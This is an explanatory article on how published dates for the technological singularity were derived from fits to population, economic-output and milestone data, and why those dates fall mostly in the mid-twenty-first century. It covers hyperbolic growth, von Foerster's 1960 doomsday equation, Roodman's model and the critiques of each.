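# Published dates for the technological singularity: how they were derived and why they cluster in the mid-twenty-first century

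## What a singularity date is and how a growth curve yields one

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which technological change becomes so fast, or machine intelligence so great, that earlier patterns of human life no longer hold. Since 1960, physicists, historians, economists and futurists have published dates for it, many of them between the 2020s and the 2050s. Some dates come from an equation fitted to historical data, while others are an author's own estimate based on the progress of computing. Both are called "singularity dates", so the term alone doesn't indicate how a year such as 2029 or 2045 was derived.

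### Three meanings of the word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no finite value. For example, 1 divided by a positive number grows without limit as that number shrinks towards zero, and has no value at zero. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) gives the definition relevant to dates, in which a quantity that changes over time has a singularity at a finite date t* if it goes to infinity as time approaches t*.

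The word "singularity" entered discussions of history through a conversation between Stanislaw Ulam and his friend John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who created much of game theory. Ulam (1958) recalled it in *John von Neumann*, a year after von Neumann's death in February 1957. They had discussed the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. The words are Ulam's, though Korotayev and LePoire, in *The Singularity in Big History*, print them as von Neumann's own. The passage gives no date or equation and does not mention intelligent machines. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is less regular than the singularity of 1/x, so the phrase was probably a figure of speech. Ulam also reports that von Neumann's guesses about the Second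 World War were mostly right, but that he then expected another calamity almost at once, which did not come.

Writers on artificial intelligence use "singularity" for a runaway growth of machine intelligence, an idea that goes back to the "intelligence explosion" of the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. The economist Ihor Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, distinguishes a weak form, in which machines come to exceed human intelligence, from a strong form, in which machine intelligence goes to infinity in a finite time. The weak form needs no special kind of growth, since machines could overtake people even if their intelligence grew linearly or more slowly. Its date depends on how one defines the human level, and definitions vary widely. The strong form doesn't depend on that definition, because a quantity that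 goes to infinity passes every finite level, but it requires a very particular growth curve.

The remaining sense of "singularity" comes from Big History, the study of the cosmos, life and humanity as one history. Big Historians often divide this history into thresholds of rising complexity, with the agricultural revolution as the seventh and the modern revolution as the eighth. Korotayev and LePoire describe two "arms" in it. In the first, matter formed galaxies, stars and planets at an ever slower pace after the Big Bang. In the second, life, humans and civilisations on Earth have grown more complex at an ever faster pace. The singularity of Big History is a turning point in this second arm, and it need not involve infinity or computers. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, expects a global "polyfurcation" (a branching into several possible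 futures) near the middle of this century, and some colleagues connect such a date with Threshold 9, the next major transition.

The distinction between these meanings matters for 2045, the date made famous by the futurist Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Korotayev (2025) points out in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* that Kurzweil calls the acceleration of history exponential throughout. An exponential curve has no mathematical singularity, so 2045 cannot be the t* of the growth Kurzweil describes, and he must have arrived at it some other way.

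### Growth with an end date and growth without one

A quantity x grows exponentially when it increases by a constant percentage per unit of time, written dx/dt = rx, where r is the growth rate. At 7 per cent a year, it doubles roughly every ten years, indefinitely. It becomes enormous, but it is still finite on any given date.

In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself rises with size. Suppose that the rate is x/C, where C is a constant. The amount added each year is then the rate times the size, which gives

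dx/dt = x²/C.

The easiest way to see what follows is to watch the reciprocal, 1/x. Under this equation 1/x falls by exactly 1/C every year, and a quantity that loses the same amount every year reaches zero on a definite date. Call that date t*. Before it, 1/x = (t* − t)/C, or, turned over,

x = C/(t* − t).

When 1/x arrives at zero, x is infinite.

Round numbers help. Let the quantity have size 1 in year 0, and let C be 800. Then t* is the year 800.

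| Year | Size x | Growth per year | 1/x | Years left to t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.125% | 1 | 800 |
| 400 | 2 | 0.25% | 0.5 | 400 |
| 600 | 4 | 0.5% | 0.25 | 200 |
| 700 | 8 | 1% | 0.125 | 100 |
| 750 | 16 | 2% | 0.0625 | 50 |
| 775 | 32 | 4% | 0.03125 | 25 |

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The waiting times are 400 years, 200, 100, 50 and so on, and their total never exceeds 800 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. After ten doublings the quantity is 1,024, with a little over nine months left. After twenty it is above a million, with less than seven hours left. For most of the 800 years, though, an observer would have seen very little growth.

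Kendiukhov's model gives one reason a quantity might grow at a rate proportional to the square of its size. As long as human engineers of fixed ability design the machines, machine intelligence grows by a constant percentage. Once the machines do the designing, that percentage rises in proportion to their own intelligence, so the growth rate is proportional to its square. Real research may not work this way, but the model shows that a small change in assumptions can turn a curve without an end date into a curve with one.

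Bellina and colleagues solve the general case, dx/dt = ax^b, and find a finite t* whenever the exponent b is greater than 1. How far away t* lies depends heavily on b. With the starting size and starting growth rate of the example, lowering b from 2 to 1.5 moves the date from the year 800 to the year 1600. At 1.1 the date is the year 8000, and at exactly 1 the growth is exponential and there is no such date. Some growth that is faster than exponential also never reaches infinity at a finite date. Kendiukhov gives the case in which the percentage growth rate rises only with the logarithm of size, which produces an exponential of an exponential.

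Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve, speeding up at first and then slowing towards a ceiling. In the standard equation, dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K), K is the ceiling. While x is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1, so the early part of the curve looks just like an exponential. Growth begins to slow at the inflection point, which in this equation is at half the ceiling.

### Estimating t* from data

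A researcher who believes that past values of x follow a hyperbola can find t* by plotting 1/x against time, drawing a straight line through the points, and extending it to zero. In the table, 1/x falls from 1 to 0.5 in the first 400 years, so it needs another 400 to reach zero. Bellina and colleagues fit their dates this way.

The other common method is to try out candidate dates. For each candidate t*, the researcher fits a curve of the form C/(t* − t) to the observations, where t* − t is the number of years from an observation to the candidate date, and then adds up the squared distances between the observations and the curve. The candidate with the smallest sum is the "least squares" date.

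A log-log plot makes the comparison visible. Both axes run in powers of ten, so equal distances stand for equal ratios. When size is plotted against years remaining, a hyperbola becomes a straight line that rises tenfold each time the remaining years shrink to a tenth, while an exponential is curved. (An exponential is straight when only the vertical axis runs in powers of ten.) A wrong t* also bends the hyperbola's line. If t* is set to 900 instead of 800 for the first four rows of the table, the slope between neighbouring points climbs from about 1.2 to 1.7 in absolute value instead of staying at 1.

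Researchers usually report the quality of a fit as R², the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for. R² is 1 when every point lies on the curve and 0 when the curve does no better than a flat line at the average. Korotayev, who first published his analysis in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), used the Modis–Kurzweil list of 27 milestones, which runs from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet. He fitted a hyperbola and an exponential to the milestone rate, which is one divided by the number of years between one milestone and the next. The hyperbola had an R² of 0.999 and the exponential had an R² of 0.28.

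The same figure is a much weaker guide to the date. For a milestone 11,000 years ago, moving t* by 30 years changes the time remaining by about 0.3 per cent, too little to see on a log-log plot. Only the last few points can distinguish one candidate date from another, even when the curve fits very well across billions of years.

Two treatments of this list show the effect. Korotayev gets a date of 2029, while Bellina and colleagues get about 2058, give or take 18 years. Twenty of the 29 years between them seem to come from the year each counts back from. Theodore Modis, who compiled the list, counted back from 2000, as Korotayev notes, while Bellina and colleagues count the same figures back from 2020. The remaining nine years probably come from the fitting. Bellina and colleagues make their line pass through the last measured gap between milestones, which is 45 years, and divide that gap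 by a slope of 0.513, which puts t* about 88 years after the milestone at the start of that gap. Although the list goes back ten billion years, their date would be about 20 years earlier if Modis had set those two milestones 35 years apart.

Measurement errors have a similar effect. If the size in year 700 of the worked example were 7 instead of 8, a line through the points for 600 and 700 would cross zero in 833. Real growth is also irregular. Kendiukhov added random shocks to a hyperbolic model that, without them, reached infinity after 25 periods. With the shocks, it reached infinity anywhere between 25 and 200 periods, and in some runs it did not do so within the 200 periods simulated. He also found that strong shocks can make hyperbolic growth look exponential.

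### What the infinity means

No population, economy or computer becomes infinite, so a quantity that has so far followed x = C/(t* − t) must leave that curve by roughly t* at the latest. Kendiukhov quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who call singularities mathematical idealisations that foreshadow a change of regime. Korotayev similarly interprets t* as the sign of an inflection point.

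Bellina and colleagues are more sceptical. Part of their case is that people and inventions come in whole units, and a model that moves in steps never reaches infinity on any finite date. In the worked example, if the quantity grows only once a year, by x²/800 each time, it is about 160 in the year 800 and still finite in 801. But a dozen years later the same rule gives a number with 24 digits, so the equation still fails shortly after the year 800.

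Their other argument is stronger. A simple growth equation leaves out food supply, energy costs and limits on the number of researchers. Whatever ends the trend is not in the equation, so the equation cannot be used to predict when the trend will break or in which direction. The break may come long before t*. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated a t* of 2026 for world population, but population began to fall away from its hyperbola in the early 1970s. Korotayev and LePoire are interested in the trend but also warn that a trend towards a singularity does not mean that the singularity will happen.

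Authors have drawn their dates from five kinds of evidence: world population, economic output, lists of milestones, computing power, and expert judgement. They can fit a hyperbola to population, output or milestones. Computing power has grown roughly exponentially, so an author who uses it must decide what level of computing would count as the singularity. Experts name a year or give a probability for one.

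## Dates from world population

The oldest of these dates comes from world population growth. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, calculated that the population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had over the previous two thousand years. Von Foerster, of the University of Illinois, was a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students.

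### How the authors arrived at 2026

Their reasoning starts with a population that has unlimited food and faces no hazards. Births then exceed deaths by a constant percentage, and growth is exponential. Biologists usually assume instead that the percentage falls as numbers rise, because crowded animals compete for food. The result is a logistic curve, which fits the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes reasonably well.

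Von Foerster and his students thought people were different because they can communicate. Flies in a bottle can only compete, but people can form coalitions against hunger, disease and the weather. In the language of game theory, humanity comes to resemble a single player whose opponent is nature. A larger population can then form a better coalition, so the growth rate may rise with numbers instead of falling. The authors made the rate proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the population and k is a constant to be found from the data. Solving the equation gives

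N = K/(t* − t)^k.

If k is 1, this is the hyperbola C/(t* − t) again, with K in the place of C.

To test the idea they collected 24 published estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and dropped any that seemed to be copies of one another. The least-squares fit gave these values:

| Constant | Best value | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| t* (year) | 2026.87 | ± 5.50 |
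| K | 179 billion | ± 14 billion |
| k | 0.990 | ± 0.009 |

The estimates typically lay about 7 per cent from the curve. With k so close to 1, population takes roughly half of the remaining time to double. (The article prints 0.445 of the remaining time, but its own formula gives 0.50.)

The decimal .87 corresponds to the middle of November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, and pointed to the margin of five and a half years. That margin, from May 2021 to May 2032, covers only the uncertainty of fitting this particular curve and does not allow for a change in how people reproduce.

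To support their date, the authors claimed that earlier rulers could have predicted doomsday from the same equation and the population evidence of their own times, Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own margin at about 10. The article shows no working for these figures, and the improvement is smaller than it looks because each ruler lived closer to the date than the one before. Counting from 800, 1600 and 1810, the rulers had about 1,230, 430 and 220 years to go. Each margin, including the authors' 10 years out of 67, is therefore roughly a seventh to a quarter of the time remaining.

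Modern reconstructions make even those margins doubtful. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted the data from 10,000 BCE to 1700 with a curve whose growth rate has a constant part and a part that rises with population. The curve reaches infinity in 3130, so a scholar in 1700 who used it with today's estimates would have been eleven centuries late. Extrapolating from a different period can give a date that is too early. In an October 2026 essay in *Science*, summarised in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), the economist Javier Birchenall argues that an observer in 200 BCE who projected Neolithic trends forward would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

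The curve also gives odd results when run backwards, as the paper acknowledges. It puts about 200,000 people on Earth a million years ago and a single person 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The paper's explanation is that the assumption of communication loses its meaning that far back.

### The critics and the replies

*Science* printed letters from mathematicians and demographers in 1961. Some of them called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). The demographer Ansley Coale wrote one of the letters, "Population Density and Growth", and the authors' reply was several times as long. Another demographer, Harold Dorn, dismissed the forecast in the same journal in 1962, and the authors replied again.

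The exchange reflected a disagreement about method. Demographers explain population change through fertility and mortality, and project it by estimating how each will develop. Von Foerster and his colleagues added people's ability to communicate and so to enlarge their resources, and took the long record of total population as evidence that this ability outweighed crowding. A demographer could object that total population doesn't explain why women have the number of children they do, and von Foerster and his colleagues could answer that it had followed one simple rule through several technological revolutions. Both points are fair, but only the demographers' approach gives a reason to expect the rule to fail.

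Demographers also objected that a pregnancy takes nine months, so doubling times cannot shrink towards zero (Newkey-Burden, 2026, *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*). Growth would reach its biological limit well before the doubling time fell to nine months. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the world's people. If every one of them had a baby every year and nobody died, population would grow by about 25 per cent a year, and the curve reaches that rate four years before t*. The end of the curve is therefore impossible, but that is no reason to distrust its figure for 1980 or 1990.

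Scholars still disagree about how seriously the authors meant the date. The historian Alan MacEachern found a withering rebuttal in von Foerster's papers, written in response to a letter that *Science* was about to print. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern (2026) writes that von Foerster had to revise the rebuttal in a hurry when he learnt that the letter was itself a joke. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that the article was tongue-in-cheek and that its real subject was self-regulation.

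The last page of the article supports Rocha. It proposes a "peoplo-stat", a kind of thermostat that would keep the population steady by halving the birth rate and reducing the average family to a little over two children. SciTechDaily notes that textbooks of genetics, ecology and demography nevertheless kept citing the equation into the 1980s, usually at face value.

### More people, more inventions

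The 1960 article says little about how cooperation turns into population growth. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism based on two assumptions. The first, from Malthus, is that technology determines how many people the Earth can support, and that population soon rises to that limit. The second is that a population ten times as large produces ten times as many useful ideas, and that each idea, such as the plough, still benefits everyone.

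Let A be the number of people that technology can support. If each person has the same small chance of improving technology, A grows at a percentage rate proportional to the population N. This rate can be written as N/C, where C is a constant. Under Malthus's assumption that N keeps up with A, N grows at the same rate, so dN/dt = N²/C, whose solution is a hyperbola.

If C is 200 billion, which is close to the fitted value, 2 billion people together raise the Earth's capacity by 1 per cent a year. Population growth in the last decades before the article agrees quite well with this rule. According to a booklet from the environmental group Quaker Earthcare Witness (2021), world population rose from 2 billion in 1930 to 3 billion in 1960. That is about 1.35 per cent a year, compared with the 1.25 per cent that the rule gives for a population of 2.5 billion.

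Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. The theory implies that larger populations advance faster, and by about 1500 the Old World was indeed the most advanced, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This support is independent because it doesn't rely on how world population grew over time. But the comparison covers only a handful of places, which also differed in crops, animals and climate.

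The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza also arrived at growth proportional to N², the square of the population, but he attributed it to information passing through humanity as a whole. His model includes a minimum time for change, roughly a human generation, so population levels off instead of going to infinity.

Both accounts offer an explanation for the hyperbola, but they depend on better technology leading to more people. If people use it to live better and have fewer children, ideas may go on accumulating while population stops following the curve.

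### The curve against the count

Anyone can now check the forecast against more than sixty years of counts. A simplified version rounds the exponent to 1 and the date to 2027, with a constant about a fifth larger than the original:

N = 215,000/(2027 − t) million.

The table compares it with the original fit and the actual population. Quaker Earthcare Witness gives the years in which population reached 3, 4, 5 and 7 billion. The 1994 figure comes from Moffett (1994), the 1997 figure comes from Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997), and the 2023 figure is the World Bank count that Yakovenko uses. The original curve's values are for the middle of each year.

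| Year | Actual (billions) | Original 1960 curve | Simplified curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1974 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| 1997 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| 2000 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| 2011 | 7.0 | 12.0 | 13.4 |
| 2020 | 7.8 | 28.6 | 30.7 |
| 2023 | 8.1 | 53.8 | 53.8 |

The simplified curve almost exactly matches the actual population in 1974, but it is nearly a third too high in 2000 and gives four times the actual population in 2020. The original curve stays close to the actual population for longer. The population remained above that curve for three decades and dropped below it only in the early 1990s.

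This helps to explain why sources disagree about when the forecast failed. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates growth's divergence from the hyperbola to the 1960s, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) describes the divergence as evident since the late 1970s. But MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation stayed relatively accurate until around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, puts population ahead of the forecast in 1994, though the gap was then so small that whether population was ahead or behind depends on which population estimate is used.

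The choice of constants accounts for some of the disagreement. The rest disappears once growth rates are separated from totals:

| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth on the original curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1974 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1974–1987 | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 1987–2011 | 1.4% | 3.9% |

After the early 1970s the growth rate was falling instead of rising, so by that test the pattern had ended. But population had grown faster than the curve in the 1960s and was about an eighth above it in 1974, and slower growth took some twenty years to close the gap. The forecast for 1990 was therefore accurate partly because two errors cancelled, and anyone who checked only the total population would have missed the change for two decades. According to Nautilus' summary of Birchenall, official projections repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s, while the hyperbola came closer.

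Yakovenko dates the departure even later, to about 2000. He plots 1/N against time and finds a nearly straight line from 1800 that would reach zero in 2030. But his constants give about 3.5 billion people for 1960 and 8.5 billion for 2000, well above the actual numbers. Such gaps are hard to see on a plot of 1/N because the values for recent decades are all close to zero. The plot is therefore a poor way to date the departure, though it is convenient for finding t*.

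Other fits give dates from 2026 to about 2100. Sebastian von Hoerner repeated the calculation in 1975 and also got 2026, according to *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018). *Hominid evolution* (2010) gives a hyperbola with a date near 2040 that agrees well with the data before 2000. Johansen and Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050, and Yakovenko notes that their exponents were within 14 per cent of 1 in every case. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, even a date around 2100 fits reasonably well with an exponent of 1.17. Bellina and colleagues got 2084 by refitting with data up to 2020.

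Slower growth pushes the singularity date back. On a hyperbola with an exponent of 1, the number of years left until t* is 1 divided by the growth rate. The average growth rate of 1960–1974 puts t* about 49 years after the middle of that period, in 2016. The average rate of 1987–2011 puts it 71 years after 1999, in 2070. Repeatedly fitting the same curve to a population that is leaving the hyperbola will therefore keep producing later singularity dates.

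### Why the date passed quietly

Demographers call the change that ended hyperbolic growth the demographic transition. Death rates fall first, as medicine, sanitation and food supplies improve, while families remain large. Population then grows unusually fast, as it did when von Foerster was writing. Birth rates fall later, and Canal 26's *Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco* (2026) names urbanisation and wider access to education among the reasons. The population keeps rising for decades afterwards because the large generations born earlier are still having children. Moffett described this stage in 1994, when the growth rate had fallen from its peak but the population was still rising steeply.

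Cohen attributes the error to von Foerster's failure to allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does leave this out, but the article ends by recommending that people have fewer children. Von Foerster and his coauthors expected control over family size to be extraordinarily difficult to establish, and they mentioned heavy taxes on larger families among the measures others had suggested. According to SciTechDaily, the world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, so the cut they asked for has happened, mostly without the kind of central control they imagined. Population still grows because people also live longer and many countries have young populations.

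The demographic transition broke the feedback loop between population and technology, because inventions no longer led to more people. Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that this cancelled the singularity the population curve had pointed to, and that artificial intelligence might restore the loop by letting people buy machines to do research instead of waiting for more researchers to be born. Whether or not he is right, population totals can no longer measure technological progress as they may have done under Malthusian conditions. A date extrapolated from them is therefore weak evidence of when machines or inventions will transform human life.

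On 13 November 2026 world population was a little over 8 billion. Gibbs reported that day that many countries were worrying about low birth rates and ageing populations, nearly the opposite of what the article had warned of. The United Nations expects growth to continue but keep slowing. Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026) reports that the UN projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and a population of about 10.2 billion at the end of the century.

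Yakovenko's forecast is much lower. He modifies his hyperbola so that population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030, the year in which the original curve reaches infinity. The 2023 count was already within 170 million of that peak, about two years' growth at the average pace since 2011, so population has probably passed his maximum several years before 2030.

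## Dates from the size of the world economy

The world economy kept growing after world population stopped following a hyperbola. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) puts gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, at about $74 trillion in 2019 (in 1990 prices), twice its level in 2000. Research takes money, equipment and education as well as people, and Roodman considers output a better indicator of a society's capacity to innovate than population is. Several authors have looked for a t* in economic data, and their dates range from 1987 to the late 2060s.

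### How output can feed on itself

Roodman illustrates the feedback with an imaginary economy that has four inputs: labour, capital (buildings and machines), skills, and technology (knowledge of how to make things). Doubling the first three is like adding a second copy of the economy, so output doubles. Doubling technology as well doubles what the other inputs produce, so output quadruples. Each input starts at 1, and every generation adds to each input as many units as the economy was producing when the generation began.

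| Generation | Each input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| First | 2 | 4 |
| Second | 6 | 36 |
| Third | 42 | 1,764 |

Output grows fourfold, then ninefold, then 49-fold. If technology stayed at 1 while the other inputs followed the same rule, output would only double each generation, which is exponential growth.

In Robert Solow's growth model, which economists have taught since the 1950s, technology improves at a fixed rate however much a society invests, so growth settles at a constant percentage rate instead of exploding. Roodman finds this assumption about technology implausible, because societies spend more on research as they get richer. When he lets societies invest output in technology and every other input, the modelled economy either explodes in finite time or decays towards zero.

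Labour grows along with everything else in his example, but it doesn't have to. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, hold population fixed and let technology A grow according to

dA/dt = bA^θK^β,

where K is capital, b is a constant, θ measures how much existing knowledge helps researchers find more, and β measures how much capital helps them. Part of each year's output becomes new capital. Technology and capital then both go to infinity at a finite date if θ + β is greater than 1. With θ at 0.7 and capital fixed, technology would never get there. With β at 0.5 and capital growing, it would.

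Most economists have doubted that real research meets this condition. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, says they set explosive models aside because productivity growth had not accelerated in recent years and because the models assume no diminishing returns to spending on invention. Roodman replies that an explosion can happen even when ideas get harder to find, as long as spending on the search rises fast enough. Faster computer chips, for instance, cost more and more to develop, but the world also has more to spend on them than ever.

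### The quadratic hyperbola and the date of 2005

Korotayev and the economist Artemy Malkov, in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, derive a curve for output from the population hyperbola. They start with the surplus per person, which is output beyond what people need to keep their numbers steady. In a Malthusian economy, this surplus lasts only while technology keeps improving, because otherwise population growth uses it up. The surplus is therefore proportional to the rate of technological progress, which Kremer assumes is proportional to population. If population doubles, the surplus per person doubles and the total surplus quadruples.

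Total surplus thus rises with the square of population. Since population follows C/(t* − t), output G should approximately follow

G = C/(t* − t)²,

with a different constant C. The approximation ignores the subsistence part of output, which matters less as the surplus grows. On this "quadratic" hyperbola, output quadruples each time the remaining years halve, and its growth rate is 2 divided by the years remaining, twice the rate for population.

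Korotayev and Malkov fitted the curve to the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of world output from the year 1 to 1973. The best-fitting t* was 2005.56, or Saturday 23 July 2005. Maddison published his figures in 2001, and Korotayev and Malkov used them to show that von Foerster could have announced an "economic doomsday" if he had had them. They never offered the date as a forecast.

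The curve fits the data closely, with an R² of 0.9986. But a simple hyperbola fits almost as well, with an R² of 0.9956, and gives a t* of 1987, more than 18 years away from the curve's date. The derivation also implies that population and output have the same t*, but the best fit for population in the same data gives 2014.

The curve stopped matching actual output well before 2005. It puts output in 1990 at about $72 trillion, close to Roodman's figure for 2019. For 2000 it gives roughly $560 trillion, about fifteen times the actual figure.

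### The 2052 estimate

Johansen and Sornette used United Nations estimates of population from the year 0 to 1998, estimates of world output for the same period by the economist J. Bradford DeLong, and share indices. The longest index was a version of the Dow Jones average of American shares that goes back to 1790. Their abstract gives the same date, 2052 ± 10, for both population and the economy.

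A plain power law, in which population rises as the remaining years shrink, gave 2078. Actual growth deviates from any such curve, and Johansen and Sornette thought the deviations might follow a pattern. They added waves that get shorter as t* approaches, each about 2.7 times as long as the next. If one wave peaked 270 years before t*, the next would peak 100 years before it and the one after that 37 years before it. Physicists call such waves log-periodic because they are evenly spaced when the remaining time is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Similar waves occur in some materials before they break, and the two physicists had reported them in share prices before crashes. If the waves in population growth were real, they would help to locate t*, because they bunch together near it.

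Adding waves to the population fit cut its typical error to about a quarter of its previous size and moved the date to 2056. But the formula has seven adjustable constants for only 18 data points, which span about three and a half waves. A second solution put the date at 2079. Johansen and Sornette also acknowledge that the population figures for past centuries come from statistical models, so some of the waves may be artifacts of those models.

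The margin of ten years comes from refitting the population formula to eight versions of the data. Three versions left out early points and gave dates between 2053 and 2059. Changing the end of the record mattered more:

| Last year of population data | t* |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 |
| 1980 | 2043 |
| 1990 | 2043 |
| 1998 | 2056 |
| 1999 | 2062 |

Johansen and Sornette excluded the 1970 version, which gave 2034, as an outlier. The other seven dates lie between 2043 and 2062. The table suggests, however, that 2034 was part of the drift towards later dates that slowing population growth produces. The margin therefore describes the data available in 1999 and is a poor guide to what later data would give.

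Johansen and Sornette plotted world output with the singularity date, t*, already set at 2040, 2050 or 2060. They found all three satisfactory, so the output data did not determine a date. They also plotted the logarithm of output rather than output itself, which implies that output grows far faster than a hyperbola near t*.

The economic date comes from the Dow, for which the best fit gave 2053. Another fit with almost the same error gave 2046, and the three others that met the selection criteria gave 2067, 2009 and 2007. The best fit also predicted that the index, then around 11,000, would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020. The Dow ended 2020 at about 30,600. A note added in proof cites Nottale, Chaline and Grou, who applied the same kind of waves to 14 periods of economic crisis since the Neolithic and got 2080 ± 30. That agrees with 2052, but with a margin of 30 years, many other dates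 would agree too.

### A model with random shocks

Plagues, wars and inventions affect later growth as well as scattering the data around a curve. A society that loses a third of its people, for example, has fewer inventors afterwards. Roodman's model includes this effect. Output, G, grows at a percentage rate proportional to G^B, plus a random shock at every moment, and each shock changes the size from which the economy then grows. If B is 0, underlying growth is exponential. If B is 1, it follows a simple hyperbola, and if B is 0.5, it follows the quadratic hyperbola of Korotayev and Malkov. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55, which is close to their value although he used a much longer record.

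His series runs from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He simulated thousands of alternative histories starting from the first figure. In one of the first twenty, the economy exploded by 3000 BCE, and in others it had not exploded by 5000 CE. The median explosion date was 1527. The actual series stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

When Roodman started from output in 2019 instead, the median date was 2047, with a 95 per cent confidence range of 2031 to 2063. That range measures uncertainty in the median, not the spread of dates across the simulated histories. The estimated probability that output never explodes was 1 in 10^69, but this calculation assumes that the model has the right form. The abstract of his technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026), still gives 2047.

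Roodman also tested how well the model would have predicted each observation from earlier ones. For example, he fitted it to the data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulations. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to fit the model by then included the earlier acceleration. If the model were right, its errors would be randomly high or low, but it repeatedly underestimated output during the industrial revolution and has overestimated it four times in a row since 1990. The recent errors matter most for the 2047 date.

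### One acceleration or several

The run of errors in the nineteenth century suggests that growth may have jumped from one regime to another instead of accelerating all along. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson, as summarised by Johansen and Sornette, described DeLong's estimates as the sum of three exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry, each growing more than a hundred times faster than the one before. A sum of exponentials has no t*. Yet Hanson also plotted the same estimates against the years remaining to 2050 and got a reasonably straight line. The data are too coarse for a plot to settle which description is correct.

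Hanson's account allows for much faster growth. The world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, and if a fourth mode grew a hundred times faster than that, output would double about every ten weeks. But he counts only two past changes of mode, which is very little evidence for estimating when a third will come.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) rejected the hypothesis that the growth rate was roughly proportional to output until the twentieth century. Archaeologists' radiocarbon dates suggest that farming brought separate accelerations in different regions, and the evidence is too poor to show whether growth was speeding up before the industrial revolution. In the attached discussion, Garfinkel calls Hanson's three exponentials the neatest alternative but thinks it more likely that growth within each era was irregular, with a rough ceiling on its speed.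 A single industrial take-off from a low and uneven base would then explain most of the curve.

Much of the early output data is derived from population data. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE is $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people multiplied by $400, Maddison's estimate of a subsistence income. Roodman justifies this by noting that most people lived barely above subsistence until 1800, so output rose mainly because population did. He is probably right, but for most of its length the output record therefore cannot independently confirm the population record. The population figures are themselves uncertain. Roodman quotes Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled a widely used set, as jokingly admitting that they occasionally made numbers up.

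Small changes in assumptions about income can have large effects. To simulate growth from the year 1, Korotayev and Malkov take Maddison's income of about $444 per person and subtract $440 for subsistence, which leaves a surplus of about $4. Maddison put subsistence at $400, but Korotayev and Malkov chose a higher figure because complex societies also had to maintain roads, courts and armies. With Maddison's figure, the starting surplus and the initial rate of population growth in their equations would both be about ten times as large.

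Korotayev and Malkov, who defend long-run acceleration, argue that most of humanity already formed one system in ancient times, because crops, livestock, the wheel and iron-working spread across Eurasia and North Africa. Isolated places such as Tasmania, with about 4,000 people, hardly affect the world total. This is a good reason to study the world as a whole, but the measurements of output are still missing.

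Roodman replies that Garfinkel tested whether the exponent B is 1, but any value above 0 produces a singularity, including Roodman's own 0.55. Roodman also complains that critics rarely specify how large and how random the errors around a rival curve should be, so nobody can say which curve fits better. Another participant adds that three exponentials need more adjustable parameters than one hyperbola, so their close fit is less impressive. Roodman concedes that the accelerations may be best seen as episodes and that all of them may be in the past. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, by another defender, calls accelerating growth a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the data.

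The early data therefore support only the conclusion that growth is much faster now than it was in ancient times. They don't establish a date, because a hyperbola and a few jumps in the growth rate would both fit that pattern, and only the hyperbola has a t*.

### Whether computing can speed up the whole economy

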